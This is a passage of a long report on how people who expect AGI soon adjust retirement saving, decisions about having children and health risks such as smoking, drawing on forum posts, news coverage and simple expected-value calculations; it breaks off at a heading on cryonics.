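Jeff Kaufman's advice to keep using retirement accounts first appeared under an Effective Altruism Forum essay whose title is a claim that nobody in the speaker's organisation pays into a pension. The title exaggerates a remark the essay's writer heard at a London party in the summer of 2022. A researcher who worked on making AI share human values said that, despite government incentives, none of his colleagues took more than the minimum possible pension, because they all doubted they would need it.

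British employers have to enrol most staff in a pension automatically. If the researcher meant the minimum contribution under that system, his colleagues were all still paying in but had declined to pay more, like many British workers who stay at the rate their employer gave them. The story is also second-hand, posted on the forum by a writer who describes their own memory as "so so".

The rest of the essay describes how the writer's fear grew between 2017 and 2023. After the party, they spent weeks wondering whether to put less into their pension. By February 2023 they felt a vague sense of doom most mornings, though they suspected it came partly from the dark winter, an anxious temperament and the lack of secure funding for the project they lived on. A month later, when a friend asked for their probability of doom, they said "maybe like 20%". A probability of 20 percent is hardly a reason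 by itself to change how much one saves. In the earlier life-cycle example, a 20 percent chance that savings will be useless lowers the best saving rate from 36 percent to 31 percent if γ is 1, and by less if γ is higher.

The essay mentions the pension once more, in its account of an AI governance event the writer hosted for about 70 people in June 2023. Guests put notes on a chart to show when they expected AGI and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The largest cluster was around AGI in about 20 years with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and the second largest was around AGI in about seven years with a 75 percent chance. Looking at the second cluster, the writer wondered whether the pension was a waste of money. The essay ends that evening, with no decision about the pension.

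Some readers replied that they still paid into their pensions. One suggested that people who work on preventing global catastrophes could see their pension as a performance bonus, since they would collect it only if the work succeeded. An Australian reader regretted every dollar in their retirement fund. Google had just released its Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI had shown its video generator, Sora. The reader explained that this news had moved their median date for AGI less than the latest dates they considered plausible, which were now sooner. Those late dates matter for a pension because the chance of reaching 65 in an ordinary world depends on how likely they are.

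### From opting out to carrying on

Few people on the forums describe stopping retirement saving altogether, and those who do explain their decision the least. The Effective Altruism Forum reader who had opted out of workplace pensions said so in one sentence, without giving a timeline or a reason. One contributor to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* suggested going further and borrowing money, because a friendly superintelligence might somehow cancel the debt. The contributor jokingly added that this wasn't financial advice, and nobody in the thread said they had tried it.

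More typically, a person who expects AGI soon cuts back from a very high savings rate. One person on the Effective Altruism Forum used to aim to save 70 percent of their income and was now happy with 30 to 50 percent. They saw a meaningful chance of transformative AI within ten years, and couldn't imagine their savings mattering much if it came. Even 30 percent is about four times what American employees contribute to workplace plans on average. Under Denkenberger's proportional rule, the cut would fit someone who saw a 43 to 71 percent chance of reaching retirement without transformative AI.

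Other people have moved their savings without necessarily reducing them. One LessWrong user cut their 401(k) contribution, which they couldn't touch for almost four decades, and put more into near-term investments. Another, aged 41, expected an explosion in AI capabilities well before they turned 59½. They still used retirement accounts but preferred pre-tax ones, and saw their existing Roth accounts as insurance in case AI progress collapsed.

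The 41-year-old also thought that Kaufman's advice about Roth accounts could hurt some believers. Withdrawing the growth early can incur income tax of up to 37 percent plus the 10 percent penalty, while the top US federal rate on long-term gains in an ordinary account is 23.8 percent. The difference matters most to people who invested in AI companies early, because nearly all of their balance is growth. Kaufman replied with an example using middling tax rates, in which the Roth saver who withdrew early ended up only about $10,000 worse off on an initial $100,000 of pay. A believer who has made a fortune from AI shares may therefore avoid a Roth account for tax reasons, even while expecting to live and to need the money.

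Some people keep saving for reasons that have little to do with their forecasts, so their savings are not evidence that they privately expect an ordinary future. One LessWrong user planned to work an ordinary job, retire early and then try to do something useful in AI safety. Shorter timelines had made them consider skipping the money-making part, but the thought made them anxious, and they decided that feeling better with savings was reason enough to save. They had become slightly freer with money and were planning a trip to Thailand, a choice AI had influenced "somewhat". A reader of *Rational retirement plans* also kept saving, mainly because it made life feel normal.

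Some people gave reasons to keep saving. One LessWrong user put the odds of an acceptable outcome from AI at about 94 percent but still thought a broad index fund was worth having. It would pay off if AI turned out safe, governments provided little or no basic income, shares still produced returns and money was still useful, though the user thought this combination unlikely. In a discussion of how to invest for AGI, another person was paying the maximum into retirement accounts because they thought years of untaxed growth would probably be worth more than the 10 percent penalty for withdrawing early.

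Someone with very short timelines might save little for an unrelated reason. One reader, replying to Denkenberger, argued that a person is connected to their distant future self only by psychological continuity, so saving for retirement is rather like saving for somebody else's. On this view, people should perhaps save in the last five or ten years before they retire, but not earlier, regardless of when they expect AGI.

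These replies are mostly from 2022 to 2025. The most recent request for such stories is *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, posted on LessWrong on 18 November 2026. Annapurna (2026) asked whether the recent shift to shorter timelines had led users to stop saving, work less or get through their bucket lists. Both early replies argued against stopping. One said that people who fear falling into a permanent underclass have a reason to keep their savings, because spending them would make that outcome more likely. The other commenter said they were being more careful with money because things were going to get weird. They added that someone with an 80 percent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the remaining 20 percent, in which their whole life is ahead of them.

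Two replies can't show what LessWrong users in general are doing. But the person asking invited people who had stopped saving to reply, and neither of the first two respondents had stopped. The second reply also gives a better reason to keep some savings than to continue saving as before.

One argument for stopping is that people can start saving again later. A reader of Kaufman's LessWrong post, recalling the RAND analysts who declined a pension because they expected nuclear war, argued that the next five to ten years will show whether many of today's AGI forecasts were right. If AGI arrived and proved safe, those who had stopped could resume saving at the start of perhaps the greatest investment boom in history. But most people would need a pension least in that future. If AI stalled instead, the late starters would have no such boom to help them catch up.

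### People who save more

Like the Indian doctor who was saving for a long period of mass unemployment, a computer science student replying to Denkenberger wanted to build up money in response to AI. Once the student had any money to save, they planned to buy shares in AI companies as protection against losing their future job to automation. Such shares would do well in the circumstances the student feared, but the student had not yet bought any.

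Some of the entrepreneurs and investors Price interviewed thought they had only a few years left to get rich. Haroon Choudery, who came to the United States from Pakistan at five and now runs an AI start-up, saw the next few years as his last chance to build wealth that his children could inherit. After that, he expected people's social and economic positions to become harder to change. A pseudonymous cryptocurrency writer feared that families who failed to make money in time would become something like peasants under the people who control AI. Households have a similar motive in Caleb Maresca's model, in which they compete for AI labour. But founders and crypto investors had strong reasons to want to be rich before they thought about AGI, so the belief may have added urgency more than it changed their plans.

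The blogger behind Financial Samurai, who has put about 20 hours a week into the site since 2009, expects AI to threaten the income he makes from it. He plans to save 90 percent of his online income until the end of 2027, up from 80 percent. This income only supplements what he lives on, so saving more of it is a much smaller sacrifice than it would be for someone who lives on a wage.

People who doubt the forecast may save more too. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, told Price that he had increased his savings because of uncertainty about AI. He also warned that clever, like-minded people in the San Francisco Bay Area, who live and work together and read the same forums, can find it hard to get out of an extreme view of AI. In the life-cycle model, Thorstad's response is precautionary saving, which means saving more because future income has become less certain. A researcher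 with only his bank records could not distinguish him from a strong believer in disruption.

### Musk's advice and the replies to it

Elon Musk thinks people can stop saving because AI will make everyone rich. On a podcast in January 2026, he told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because it wouldn't matter. He predicted that AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, that humanoid robots would eventually outnumber people, and that everybody would receive a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income". He also said that within five years people would get better medical care than anyone can get now, whether or not they had savings. In July he told The Economist that money would be irrelevant by 2036. Fortune (2026) says people online quickly mocked that prediction.

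RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026) quotes Musk as saying in January that saving would be irrelevant if "any of the things that we've said are true". That condition is much too weak, because robots could outnumber people while a small group owned nearly all of them, and everyone else would still need money to buy what the robots made.

Musk's own finances are no evidence of what he believes, because he is the richest man in the world and doesn't need a pension whether or not he is right. His advice is riskiest for people ten or twenty years from retirement. A 50-year-old who stopped saving, and found at 60 that money still mattered, would have little time left to make up the shortfall.

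Allison Schrager, an economist who writes for Bloomberg, took up the argument two weeks later in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager 2026). She calls herself an AI optimist and says she has bet on the technology through her index fund. The column, also carried by Advisor Perspectives, describes a possible future in which data centres never pay off. She expects AI to cause some financial bubbles and disruption but to leave people better off overall. She thinks people should save as a hedge because nobody, including Musk, knows what will happen, and that they would need to save even in the best possible future.

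Schrager accepts that nobody would need retirement savings if AI killed everyone, but she considers that far less likely than her other scenarios and writes that it is "certainly not a possibility that should dictate anyone's retirement strategy". This is reasonable if the chance is 1 or 2 percent, but Soares puts it above 50 percent within a decade. Telling him that the future is uncertain won't change his mind, since his forecast already allows for that. If he accepted Schrager's odds, he would have good reason to open a pension.

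Other critics doubt that abundance could come so soon. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that although AI is getting cheaper, robots remain expensive and are therefore harder to deploy at scale. If she is right, desk workers could lose their jobs well before robots make food, housing and care cheap, and would have to live on their savings in between. Dean Anderson, who founded the New Zealand investment firm Kernel Wealth, told RNZ that Musk's advice was poor and a major risk for most people, though his firm depends on people continuing to invest. *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* describes a newsletter poll in which about 94 percent of roughly 200 readers said they would stick to their savings plans.

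Musk himself warned in January that a universal high income could come with social unrest, as people whose jobs no longer mattered struggled to find meaning. If the unrest began while governments were still working out how to pay that income, people with savings would be better able to wait for it.

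## Having children and forming families

Decisions about having children are harder to reverse than decisions about saving for a pension, because nobody can undo having a child and people who put it off for too long may lose the chance. Those who expect AGI soon give four main reasons for changing their family plans: the child might die young, the child might suffer, parenting takes time from urgent work, and waiting could do little harm if AI soon lets people have children much later in life.

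In February 2024, Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston, published *Raising children on the eve of AI*, probably the best-known essay on the subject. Wallace (2025), in *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, credits Wise with describing a new kind of parenting anxiety. Two years after the essay appeared, her husband, Jeff Kaufman, concluded that the couple should stop saving for retirement.

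Wise mostly pictured her children in a fairly normal future, with college and jobs, "but with better phones". She worried that preparing them for it might be like training a child as a blacksmith in 1750, when factories were coming. But factories took a long time to replace blacksmiths, and she didn't want to be a crackpot who left her children unprepared for an ordinary life. She also considers whether people should have children at all, asking separately whether it is fair to the child and how it would affect the parent's work.

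### A life cut short

If AI will probably kill everyone within ten years, a child born now would probably die before growing up, and it seems unfair to create someone who will never reach their potential. A LessWrong user who had always wanted children went further. They thought that a child's joy depends on hope for the future, so even a happy childhood would be false if the child had no future.

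Wise accepts that the child might die young but doesn't think this makes the birth unfair. She thinks a reasonably happy life is better than none, even if it is short. In her experience, most children are having a pretty good time by about the age of one, so another 5, 10 or 20 years would still be very worthwhile for them. She and Kaufman asked their older children, who said they were glad to be alive even if humans didn't last much longer.

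The children's answer is weak evidence, since few children would tell their parents anything else. Wise also mentions research in which happiness follows a U-shaped curve over life, with childhood at one of the high points. A reader objected that in other analyses happiness falls steadily with age, but children would still be among the happiest in that case. Wise admits there is little good data on how happy children are.

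Parents who answered the LessWrong user mostly agreed with Wise. One, who had a toddler, remembered being happy as a child because of books and games, without thinking about the future. Another wrote that if a happy child were certain to die in five years, that would be sad but wouldn't cancel the value of their happiness now. These replies are convincing answers to the idea that a doomed child's happiness is false, because a four-year-old can enjoy a game without believing anything about the future.

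Wise's own claim that birth benefits the child is harder to defend, because many philosophers doubt that anyone can be better off for having been born, when otherwise nobody would have existed to be worse off. But she doesn't need that claim, because if the child would be glad to have lived, it is hard to say who has been treated unfairly.

Several people pointed out that for most of history around half of all children died before adulthood, and people had children anyway. Even a very pessimistic forecast can imply a longer average life than people had before modern medicine. For example, a child with an even chance of dying at five or living to 80 has a life expectancy of about 42 years.

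The comparison with past child mortality works better for children than for parents. When children died of smallpox or fever, a couple with five children, each with an independent 50 percent chance of growing up, had a 97 percent chance that at least one would. If AI kills everyone, all five die together, so a 50 percent chance of extinction leaves the couple with only a 50 percent chance that any of them grow up. Parents may also suffer years of dread beforehand. One person expected to feel helpless to protect a baby from a hostile superintelligence, and another thought that fearing for a child would be far worse than fearing for oneself.

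Some disagreements about having children come from different forecasts about AI. One LessWrong writer thought it more likely than not that AI would kill every human within 20 years, and mourned the family they would probably never raise. A commenter replied that anyone who wanted a family had a better than 90 percent chance of raising one fairly normally. The commenter turned out to put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1 percent. People whose forecasts differ that much could give opposite advice even if they agreed completely about what makes a child's life worth living.

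### A child who suffers

People also imagine futures worse than extinction. AI could help a dictator rule forever, or keep people alive in misery for some purpose of its own. A child born now might have to live through that, whereas nobody suffers if the child is never born.

This argument usually relies on the procreation asymmetry, the view that the prospect of a miserable life is a strong reason not to create a person, but the prospect of a happy life is no reason to create one. A prospective parent who accepts this must count every chance of misery against having a child and can't offset it with the chance of happiness. However, some chance of misery has always existed, so the same reasoning would have ruled out every child ever born. One LessWrong commenter accepted that conclusion. They thought it wrong to create any human life, and worse to create one likely to end early. Their AGI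 timeline may have strengthened their view, but it can't be the reason for it, since they object to creating people under any timeline.

People who think it was acceptable to have children in 1990 need a different argument against having them now, which is that AI has made a terrible life much more likely. Some do believe this. One parent who considered even two years of a child's life worthwhile made an exception for anyone with strong fears of mass suffering. Another parent's reassurance that AI would probably kill everyone quickly doesn't address the fear that people will survive and suffer.

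Wise assumes that the worst outcome is death. She says she hasn't properly thought through futures involving dystopia or torture, and that anyone undecided should think about them more. She ends by quoting the writer C. S. Lewis, who in 1948 advised people to be doing "sensible and human things" when the atomic bomb came. A reader replying to *Raising children on the eve of AI* on LessWrong agreed that a reasonably happy life is worth having, but doubted that parents can safely assume their child will have one. The reader also suspected that many survivors of the atomic bombings would find Lewis's advice badly oversimplified.

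A milder worry is that children born now will grow up with nothing useful to do. In late 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, asked whether the last person who would ever be employable at intellectual work had been born in 2016 or perhaps 2020. Someone replied that parents already accept this risk, because any child might be born with an intellectual disability, and that people ready to have a child would love them anyway. A parent in another discussion didn't expect their daughter ever to have a job, and thought this would help make her life satisfying.

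Both replies assume that somebody will support the child. One of Wise's readers was less confident, and wanted to leave their children assets and social status because hard work might no longer be enough to get ahead. Each child becomes more expensive under disruption, because a couple who planned to pay for 20 years of upbringing might have to provide an income for life. That is a reason to have fewer children, even if every one of them would be happy.

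### Time taken from urgent work

Some people who expect AGI soon also think their work could make it safer. Suppose having a child takes up the equivalent of 18 months of a researcher's work. That is 5 percent of a 30-year career, but 30 percent of the time left if AGI is five years away. If everyone's survival depends on what happens in those years, the researcher could conclude that waiting to have a child is best for the child.

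The argument that having a child takes time away from safety research applies to very few people. A dentist who expects AGI just as soon has no such research to give up, and most safety researchers can't be sure that 18 months of their work would change anything. Researchers might also be able to recover some of that time by paying for a lot of childcare, as Wise suggests. She thinks this is still better for the children than not existing.

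Wise considers it valid to put the work first, and equally valid to make a major personal decision as one likes, even if the work suffers somewhat. She accepts that parenthood can conflict with the work, because she doubts theories that it makes people more productive, especially when applied to mothers. But she thinks it would be corrosive if people in the field came to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication. This concern is serious because the profession is small and colleagues often share friends and houses as well as offices. Such a norm would also burden mainly women, who can't delegate pregnancy as easily as childcare.

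A short timeline can also make having a baby a bad choice for people with no urgent work, because babies take sleep, money and attention at the start and many parents expect most of the rewards later. One MIRI employee thought a good childhood was worth having whatever followed, but still accepted that people who see a large chance of disaster within two years have a solid reason not to spend those years pregnant or caring for an infant. Other parents find that the rewards come sooner. One had assumed that a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years, but a month after the birth felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day.

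### Waiting until afterwards

If AI brings rapid medical progress, people might be able to have healthy children at 50 or 70. Someone who expects AGI in five years could then do their urgent work first, see how AGI turns out, and have children later in a safer world. One LessWrong user was looking forward to doing this.

Waiting looks much less attractive when all the possible futures are counted. Take a woman in her mid-thirties who thinks she has an 80 percent chance of having a child if she tries now. If she waits five years without medical progress, suppose the chance falls to 60 percent. She gives a 30 percent chance to AI that restores her fertility, a 30 percent chance to the ordinary future and a 40 percent chance to extinction before she tries. Her overall chance of having a child if she waits is then

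(0.3 × 80%) + (0.3 × 60%) + (0.4 × 0%) = 42%

Waiting lowers her chance of having a child by 38 percentage points. Only 6 of those points come from the ordinary future, where her fertility has declined. The other 32 come from the chance of extinction, in which case waiting means she never has a child who would have lived for a few years. Whether she should count that as a loss depends on whether a short, happy life is worth having. Anyone who agrees with Wise that it is should see a strong reason not to wait. That reason is much weaker for someone who would rather not have a child who dies at four.

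Age also makes a large difference. A 25-year-old can wait five years to have children with little added biological risk, but a 40-year-old mostly can't, so the same belief about AGI could lead the younger person to postpone and the older one to hurry.

Freezing eggs reduces the risk that women who wait will be unable to have the children they want, but doesn't remove it. The Information reports that doctors usually advise women under 35 to plan for one or two rounds to collect 15 eggs, which gives good odds of having one child. The odds are worse for women who start later. According to *The optimal age to freeze eggs is 19*, a LessWrong post based on an embryo selection company's model, most of the decline between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties comes from having fewer viable embryos. The post adds that official statistics obscure this because they count only the first birth from each egg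 collection and leave out second and third children. The company would profit if more women froze their eggs, but the basic decline with age is not in doubt.

The plan to wait also depends on people still wanting to raise children after AGI. The writer who mourned their future family did not want to, because they had hoped to raise children in a world like the present one, expected even a good future to be unrecognisable, and thought a simulated family life would feel less real. For someone who wants to raise children in a world like today's, waiting means giving up that wish.

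### What believers have done

In the clearest report of a changed plan, a married parent on the Effective Altruism Forum described putting a second child on hold indefinitely when their AGI timeline shortened sharply in 2020. Both partners really wanted the child and could have had one by the time of writing. In the same discussion, one writer described spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco while their wife and child lived in Boston, which they wouldn't have accepted with the 30-year timeline they held in 2019.

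A parent on LessWrong said they had not had a second child because their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 had risen from 30 percent to more than 70 percent. They thought the decision depended largely on whether a person worked on reducing AI risk and whether a child would interfere with that work, and said both were true for them. The details are so similar to the account on the other forum that both may come from the same parent, in which case two of the best accounts of someone forgoing a child because of AGI describe the same family.

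These accounts are better evidence than most forum replies, because the parents already had one child and wanted another, so a lack of interest can't explain the decision. An AI alignment researcher, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, described a weaker effect. They were convinced they wanted children in about five years, but expecting AGI soon made the decision harder, and they feared underestimating how much work they would lose. They were also considering living near their parents for help with childcare, as many people do for reasons unrelated to AGI.

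Others had children, or planned to, despite alarming forecasts. The MIRI employee, who described themselves as among the most pessimistic forecasters, was expecting a baby that year and mentioned it to show that they were following their own advice. Another LessWrong user was expecting a second child in January 2024 but had longer timelines in mind when the first was born. The Indian doctor who expected to die before 50 was avoiding long specialist training but still intended to have children. The decisions are consistent because the benefits of training come mainly at the end, whereas a child's life has value from the beginning.

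Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had his first child in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that he said on a podcast a few months later, "My kids will never be smarter than AI." He added that they would grow up far more capable than his generation and wouldn't mind AI being smarter. Having a child fits his public expectation of abundance, but he is also a billionaire who can afford any amount of childcare. The birth doesn't show that he dismisses the risk of extinction, since someone who takes that risk seriously could still have a child for Wise's reasons.

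Wise and Kaufman had their three children before she wrote the essay, and in 2024 she reported changing their upbringing only slightly. The children still went to school, partly because the pandemic had convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. The family travelled more, even when the children missed lessons, and got kittens. She kept the children away from chatbots, which some parents encourage their children to use as preparation for the future, because she thought the risk of a child falling in love with an AI or entering some other strange state of mind outweighed the benefit. She and Kaufman didn't tell the children much about AI risk, and the children seemed more worried about climate change and pandas.

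There is less evidence about partners and fertility treatment. One AI researcher who is building a shelter also avoids relationships. Aella, the sex researcher who was spending down her savings, started a chat group for women who are freezing their eggs or planning to. The Information found that it had more than 80 members, some of whom hope to store 100 eggs or more. The women's stated aim is more control over their lives, careers and families, so their egg freezing may not be a hedge by people who expect AGI.

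Egg freezing is hard to interpret even when women explain it. Fortune (2017) describes a study of 150 women who had frozen eggs by choice at eight clinics in the United States and Israel. More than 90 percent said they weren't intentionally delaying children for work or education, contrary to the popular explanation that they were putting their careers first. Most simply had no partner. A similar study of people who expect AGI within a few years might well find the same.

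### Why births are hard to interpret

No survey links AGI timelines to family plans, and the numbers are too small to tell from birth counts whether people who expect AGI soon have fewer children than others. If 10 out of 200 childless people in this group would normally have a first child each year, and short timelines prevented three of those births, seven would remain. Even if timelines had no effect, chance would produce seven or fewer births in about one year in five, so a single year's count couldn't reveal even a 30 percent fall.

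Even a larger group would be hard to compare fairly with other people. Many people in AI research are in their twenties or early thirties, have spent years in education and live in cities with very expensive housing. Plenty of them would be childless even if they had never heard of AGI. A fair comparison would be with equally young and well-educated people in the same cities, preferably ones who also work long hours.

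National birth rates can't show whether people who expect AGI soon make different decisions about having children. *Declining Birth Rates in the US* (Hotchkiss and Partey, 2026) reports that the American fertility rate reached a record low of 1.6 births per woman in 2024. It compares women of different generations at the same age and finds much less desire for children only in Generation Z, the youngest group. That generation has also grown up with the most talk of AI, but births have been falling for decades across almost all rich countries, and most of the decline came well before ChatGPT. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) attributes the decline mainly to changes in how people rank parenthood against work, leisure and other parts of adult life.

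A survey of nearly 8,000 American adults supports that explanation. In *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026) asked people to judge how satisfying various imagined lives would be. Childless people aged 25 to 34 who had never married thought that a good relationship, a good career, plenty of money and owning a home would each add much more to life than children would. Without a good relationship, they thought children would make life worse. A believer of that age with no partner or child is therefore behaving much like everyone else.

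Asking childless people for their reasons doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. In 2024 the Pew Research Center offered them ten reasons, none of which was AI. *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to* (Cohen, 2026) found that the answers were mainly about personal preference, such as not wanting children or wanting other things more. People who do mention AI tend to list it with other worries. A couple in *Maybe Baby* (Oliver, 2026) would have understood if their children had decided not to become parents, and cited war, pandemics, climate change, AI and unaffordable housing. They would probably have felt the same without AI on the list.

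The fear may also be too recent to have affected many births. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), published in September 2026, describes Molly Kinder reading predictions of human extinction on her phone after taking her children to school. If couples decided that month not to try for a baby, the effect on births would not appear until the middle of 2027.

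## Health, smoking and physical risk

Expecting AGI soon gives people less reason to avoid harms that take decades to appear, but it can also give them more reason to avoid anything that might kill them in the next few years. Which effect is larger depends on the outcome they expect and the kind of harm.

### Slow harms and sudden ones

Tobacco, a poor diet and untreated high blood pressure do most of their damage late in life. People who expect extinction within five years don't expect to live long enough to suffer it, and people who expect AI to cure every disease think doctors will be able to repair it. Both groups have less reason to protect their health now, but how much less depends on how sure they are. Lifelong smokers die about ten years early on average. If smoking shortened lives only in a future with neither extinction nor cures, someone who gave that future a 20 percent chance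 would still lose two years of life on average by smoking, and someone who gave it a 5 percent chance would lose six months.

Sudden dangers such as car crashes and drug overdoses take away whatever life a person had left, so people who think AI may greatly lengthen life have more to lose. For someone with 40 years left, a 1-in-1,000 risk of death costs 0.04 years on average, or about two weeks. An average American runs roughly that risk of dying on the roads every eight or nine years. Now take someone who sees a 30 percent chance of living another 500 years and a 70 percent chance of living only five. Their remaining life is on average

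(0.3 × 500) + (0.7 × 5) = 153.5 years

The same risk reduces this person's life expectancy by about 0.15 years, or eight weeks. They think they will probably be dead in five years, but they still have almost four times as much reason to wear a seat belt as someone who has never heard of AGI.

| Remaining life the person expects | Average | Cost of a 1-in-1,000 risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years for certain | 5 years | 2 days |
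| 5% chance of 500 years, otherwise 5 | 30 years | 11 days |
| 40 years for certain | 40 years | 2 weeks |
| 30% chance of 500 years, otherwise 5 | 154 years | 8 weeks |

With these numbers, anyone who gives the long life more than about a 7 percent chance should be more careful than the person with 40 years left, provided they value a year of life in 2500 as much as next year, which many people wouldn't. If each year is worth 3 percent less to a person than the year before it, 40 years are worth about 23 of today's years, and the gamble between 500 years and five is worth only about 13, so the believer should be the less careful of the two. Even at 1 percent a year, they should be about equally careful.

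### Food, teeth and driving

Forum users who changed how they looked after their health mostly described small changes. One contributor to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* had always gone back and forth about being a "health nut", and decided it wasn't worth it when their timelines shortened. They then tried not worrying about unhealthy food, but found that eating too much of it made them feel worse physically and mentally. Some benefits of a good diet appear within days, so they are worth having on any timeline.

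The same person ground their teeth, which could wear down the enamel and damage the jaw joint in later years. A mouth guard would help, but they found guards uncomfortable, and expecting a short future probably tipped the decision against getting one. Another reader then recommended a type that, after the first week, is worn only once every week or two. The person promised to look into it, which was sensible because a less uncomfortable guard could be worth wearing even if they benefited for only a few years.

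The same person had stopped worrying about Covid and about dying in a car. They had once cared about such risks because they put a very high expected value on their life, and that value had since gone down. If it had been high because they hoped to live for centuries, the table shows how the change could happen. Someone whose chance of living 500 years fell from 30 percent to 5 percent would go from being much more careful than average to slightly less careful than average.

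One person on the Effective Altruism Forum reported eating slightly less carefully than before, though still quite carefully. Another, in their thirties, had stopped buying NMN, a supplement sold as a treatment for ageing, because they wouldn't notice any effect for decades. Nobody has shown that NMN lengthens human life, so this person probably gave up very little. They also wanted to visit some climbing spots while they still could, and climbing there may raise their risk of dying soon more than stopping NMN did.

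A third person there was as interested in longevity as ever, partly in case AI progress slowed. They also thought AI researchers would need to keep their brains healthy to stay in control of AI. But they thought short timelines made Adderall, a prescription stimulant, more worth taking, even though they believed it could damage the brain. These views are hard to reconcile unless work in the next few years matters far more than work in later years.

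None of these people described refusing treatment for a serious illness. None reported becoming more careful about accidents either, even though several hoped for a very good future and so had more reason than most to be careful. The forum users may give little weight to distant years. They may also find it easier to drop an unpleasant precaution than to adopt a new one, and expecting AGI soon gives them a respectable reason to drop it.

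### The story about smoking

On 11 October 2026, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told CBS that many AI researchers had started smoking to show one another how firmly they believed AI would cure cancer. *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking* (Gruber, 2026) quotes him giving their reasoning as "I'm showing you my chips are all in." The interviewer, Margaret Brennan, told him it made no sense.

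Smoking does make some sense as a way to prove a belief about AGI by risking something on it, but there is almost no evidence that researchers do this. Sankar named no one, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Palantir’s CTO claims AI researchers are smoking* that Sankar cited no evidence and that it is unclear how many researchers smoke for this reason.

Sankar was also using the story to attack people he disagrees with. He called effective altruism, the movement behind much early work on AI risk, a "millenarian doomsday cult". *Smoking Becomes Trendy In Silicon Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also claimed, with no more evidence, that the great majority of American AI researchers, a group of about 2,000 people, share its worldview. The smoking story doesn't fit that accusation well, because people who expect doomsday have little reason to count on a cancer cure. TechSpot's *Some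 AI researchers are taking up smoking* (2026) suggests that the smokers may instead think there might not be a future to worry about. So even if Sankar had identified a researcher who smoked because of AI, the smoking alone wouldn't show whether that person expected abundance or extinction.

The closest thing to support for Sankar's claim is a remark by Avi Schiffmann, who runs a start-up making a wearable AI device called Friend. He told Business Insider in September that by the time a smoker got lung cancer, "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that." Schiffmann is a founder rather than a researcher, and he sounds at least half joking. He also didn't say that the prospect of a cure had led anyone to start smoking. Sankar may have had the Business Insider article in mind when he spoke a few weeks later, in which case the two reports aren't independent.

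Business Insider's reporting, which Maxwell summarises, gives more ordinary reasons for smoking in the technology industry. Cigarette breaks let founders talk to investors informally. Jake Jolis, an investor, thought founders who smoke can seem less anxious to please investors, which makes them more appealing. He had backed two smokers and both had done well, though he doesn't seek out founders who smoke. Some technology workers also come from parts of Europe and Asia where smoking is still common.

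Young Americans may be smoking more too. Kovac reports in *Is Gen Z actually smoking more?* that the share of 18- to 25-year-olds who had recently started rose from 2.2 percent in 2021 to 3.2 percent in 2025. A researcher he interviewed thinks smoking appeals to people mainly because it looks cool, and about half of the top films of 2024 contained images of tobacco. If Sankar's 2,000 researchers took up smoking at the rate for that age group, 64 of them would start in a year. Most are older and have more education than the average young adult, so the real number is probably much lower. But even a third of that rate would produce about 20 new smokers, enough for plenty of anecdotes even if none of them had a cure in mind when they started.

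### Whether a cure would make smoking safe

The bet Schiffmann described doesn't require AGI to arrive soon. Lung cancer mostly affects people over 60, so a 25-year-old who starts smoking now needs a cure by the 2060s. Many people with no opinion about AGI might expect a cure by then.

A cancer cure that came twenty years after AGI could still arrive in time for a young smoker, which weakens two common objections to counting on one. TechSpot points out that new treatments take time to go through clinical trials. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and badly designed incentives hold back a cure more than a lack of intelligence does. These are good reasons to doubt that a cure will follow within a year or two of AGI.

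The larger problem is that cancer causes only about a third of US deaths from smoking. *The data say smoking is down. The vibes say something else*, by Feltman, Kovac and colleagues, also lists heart failure and potentially fatal lung disease, along with links to type 2 diabetes, autoimmune disease and erectile dysfunction. A smoker counting on AI for a cure therefore needs it to repair the heart, arteries and lungs as well as cure tumours.

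Some of these harms begin much sooner than cancer. Nicotine raises the heart rate and blood pressure within minutes, and smoke makes blood more likely to clot. A heart attack or stroke can follow in middle age or occasionally earlier. Emphysema, in which smoke destroys the air sacs of the lungs, usually takes decades, but the air sacs don't grow back when the person quits. *Azért dohányoznak a techbrók, mert az AI úgyis megtalálja a rák gyógymódját*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, quotes a social media user who had relaxed about smoking because they expected medicine to solve every health problem in the 2030s. The user may have been joking. The site replies that a heavy smoker might not live to see the 2030s, which is unlikely for someone of 25 but a real danger for someone of 60.

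People who expect AGI to greatly extend their lives have the most to lose from an early heart attack. If smoking added a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying before AGI, it would shorten the life of someone with a 30 percent chance of living 500 years by about eight weeks on average. An ordinary lifelong smoker loses ten years, so someone who strongly expects AGI to bring either extinction or abundance has less reason to avoid cigarettes. But they would gain little from taking the risk unless they enjoy smoking a great deal.

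Someone who expects AGI within a few years might plan to smoke for five years and quit if life is still normal, much as a saver might postpone a pension. The plan has some medical support, since people who quit before about 40 avoid roughly 90% of the extra risk of death from continuing to smoke. But nicotine is addictive, and many smokers try to quit several times and fail, whereas someone who stops saving can start again by filling in a form.

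Quitting could also help a smoker benefit from a cure. Elisa Tong, a physician at UC Davis Health, encourages even people with lung cancer to quit, because the health benefits are immediate and quitting can improve the results of treatment (Howard, *How a mysterious box of tobacco industry papers*). Future treatments may work as well in people who still smoke as in those who have quit, but the first ones probably won't.

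### Cryonics

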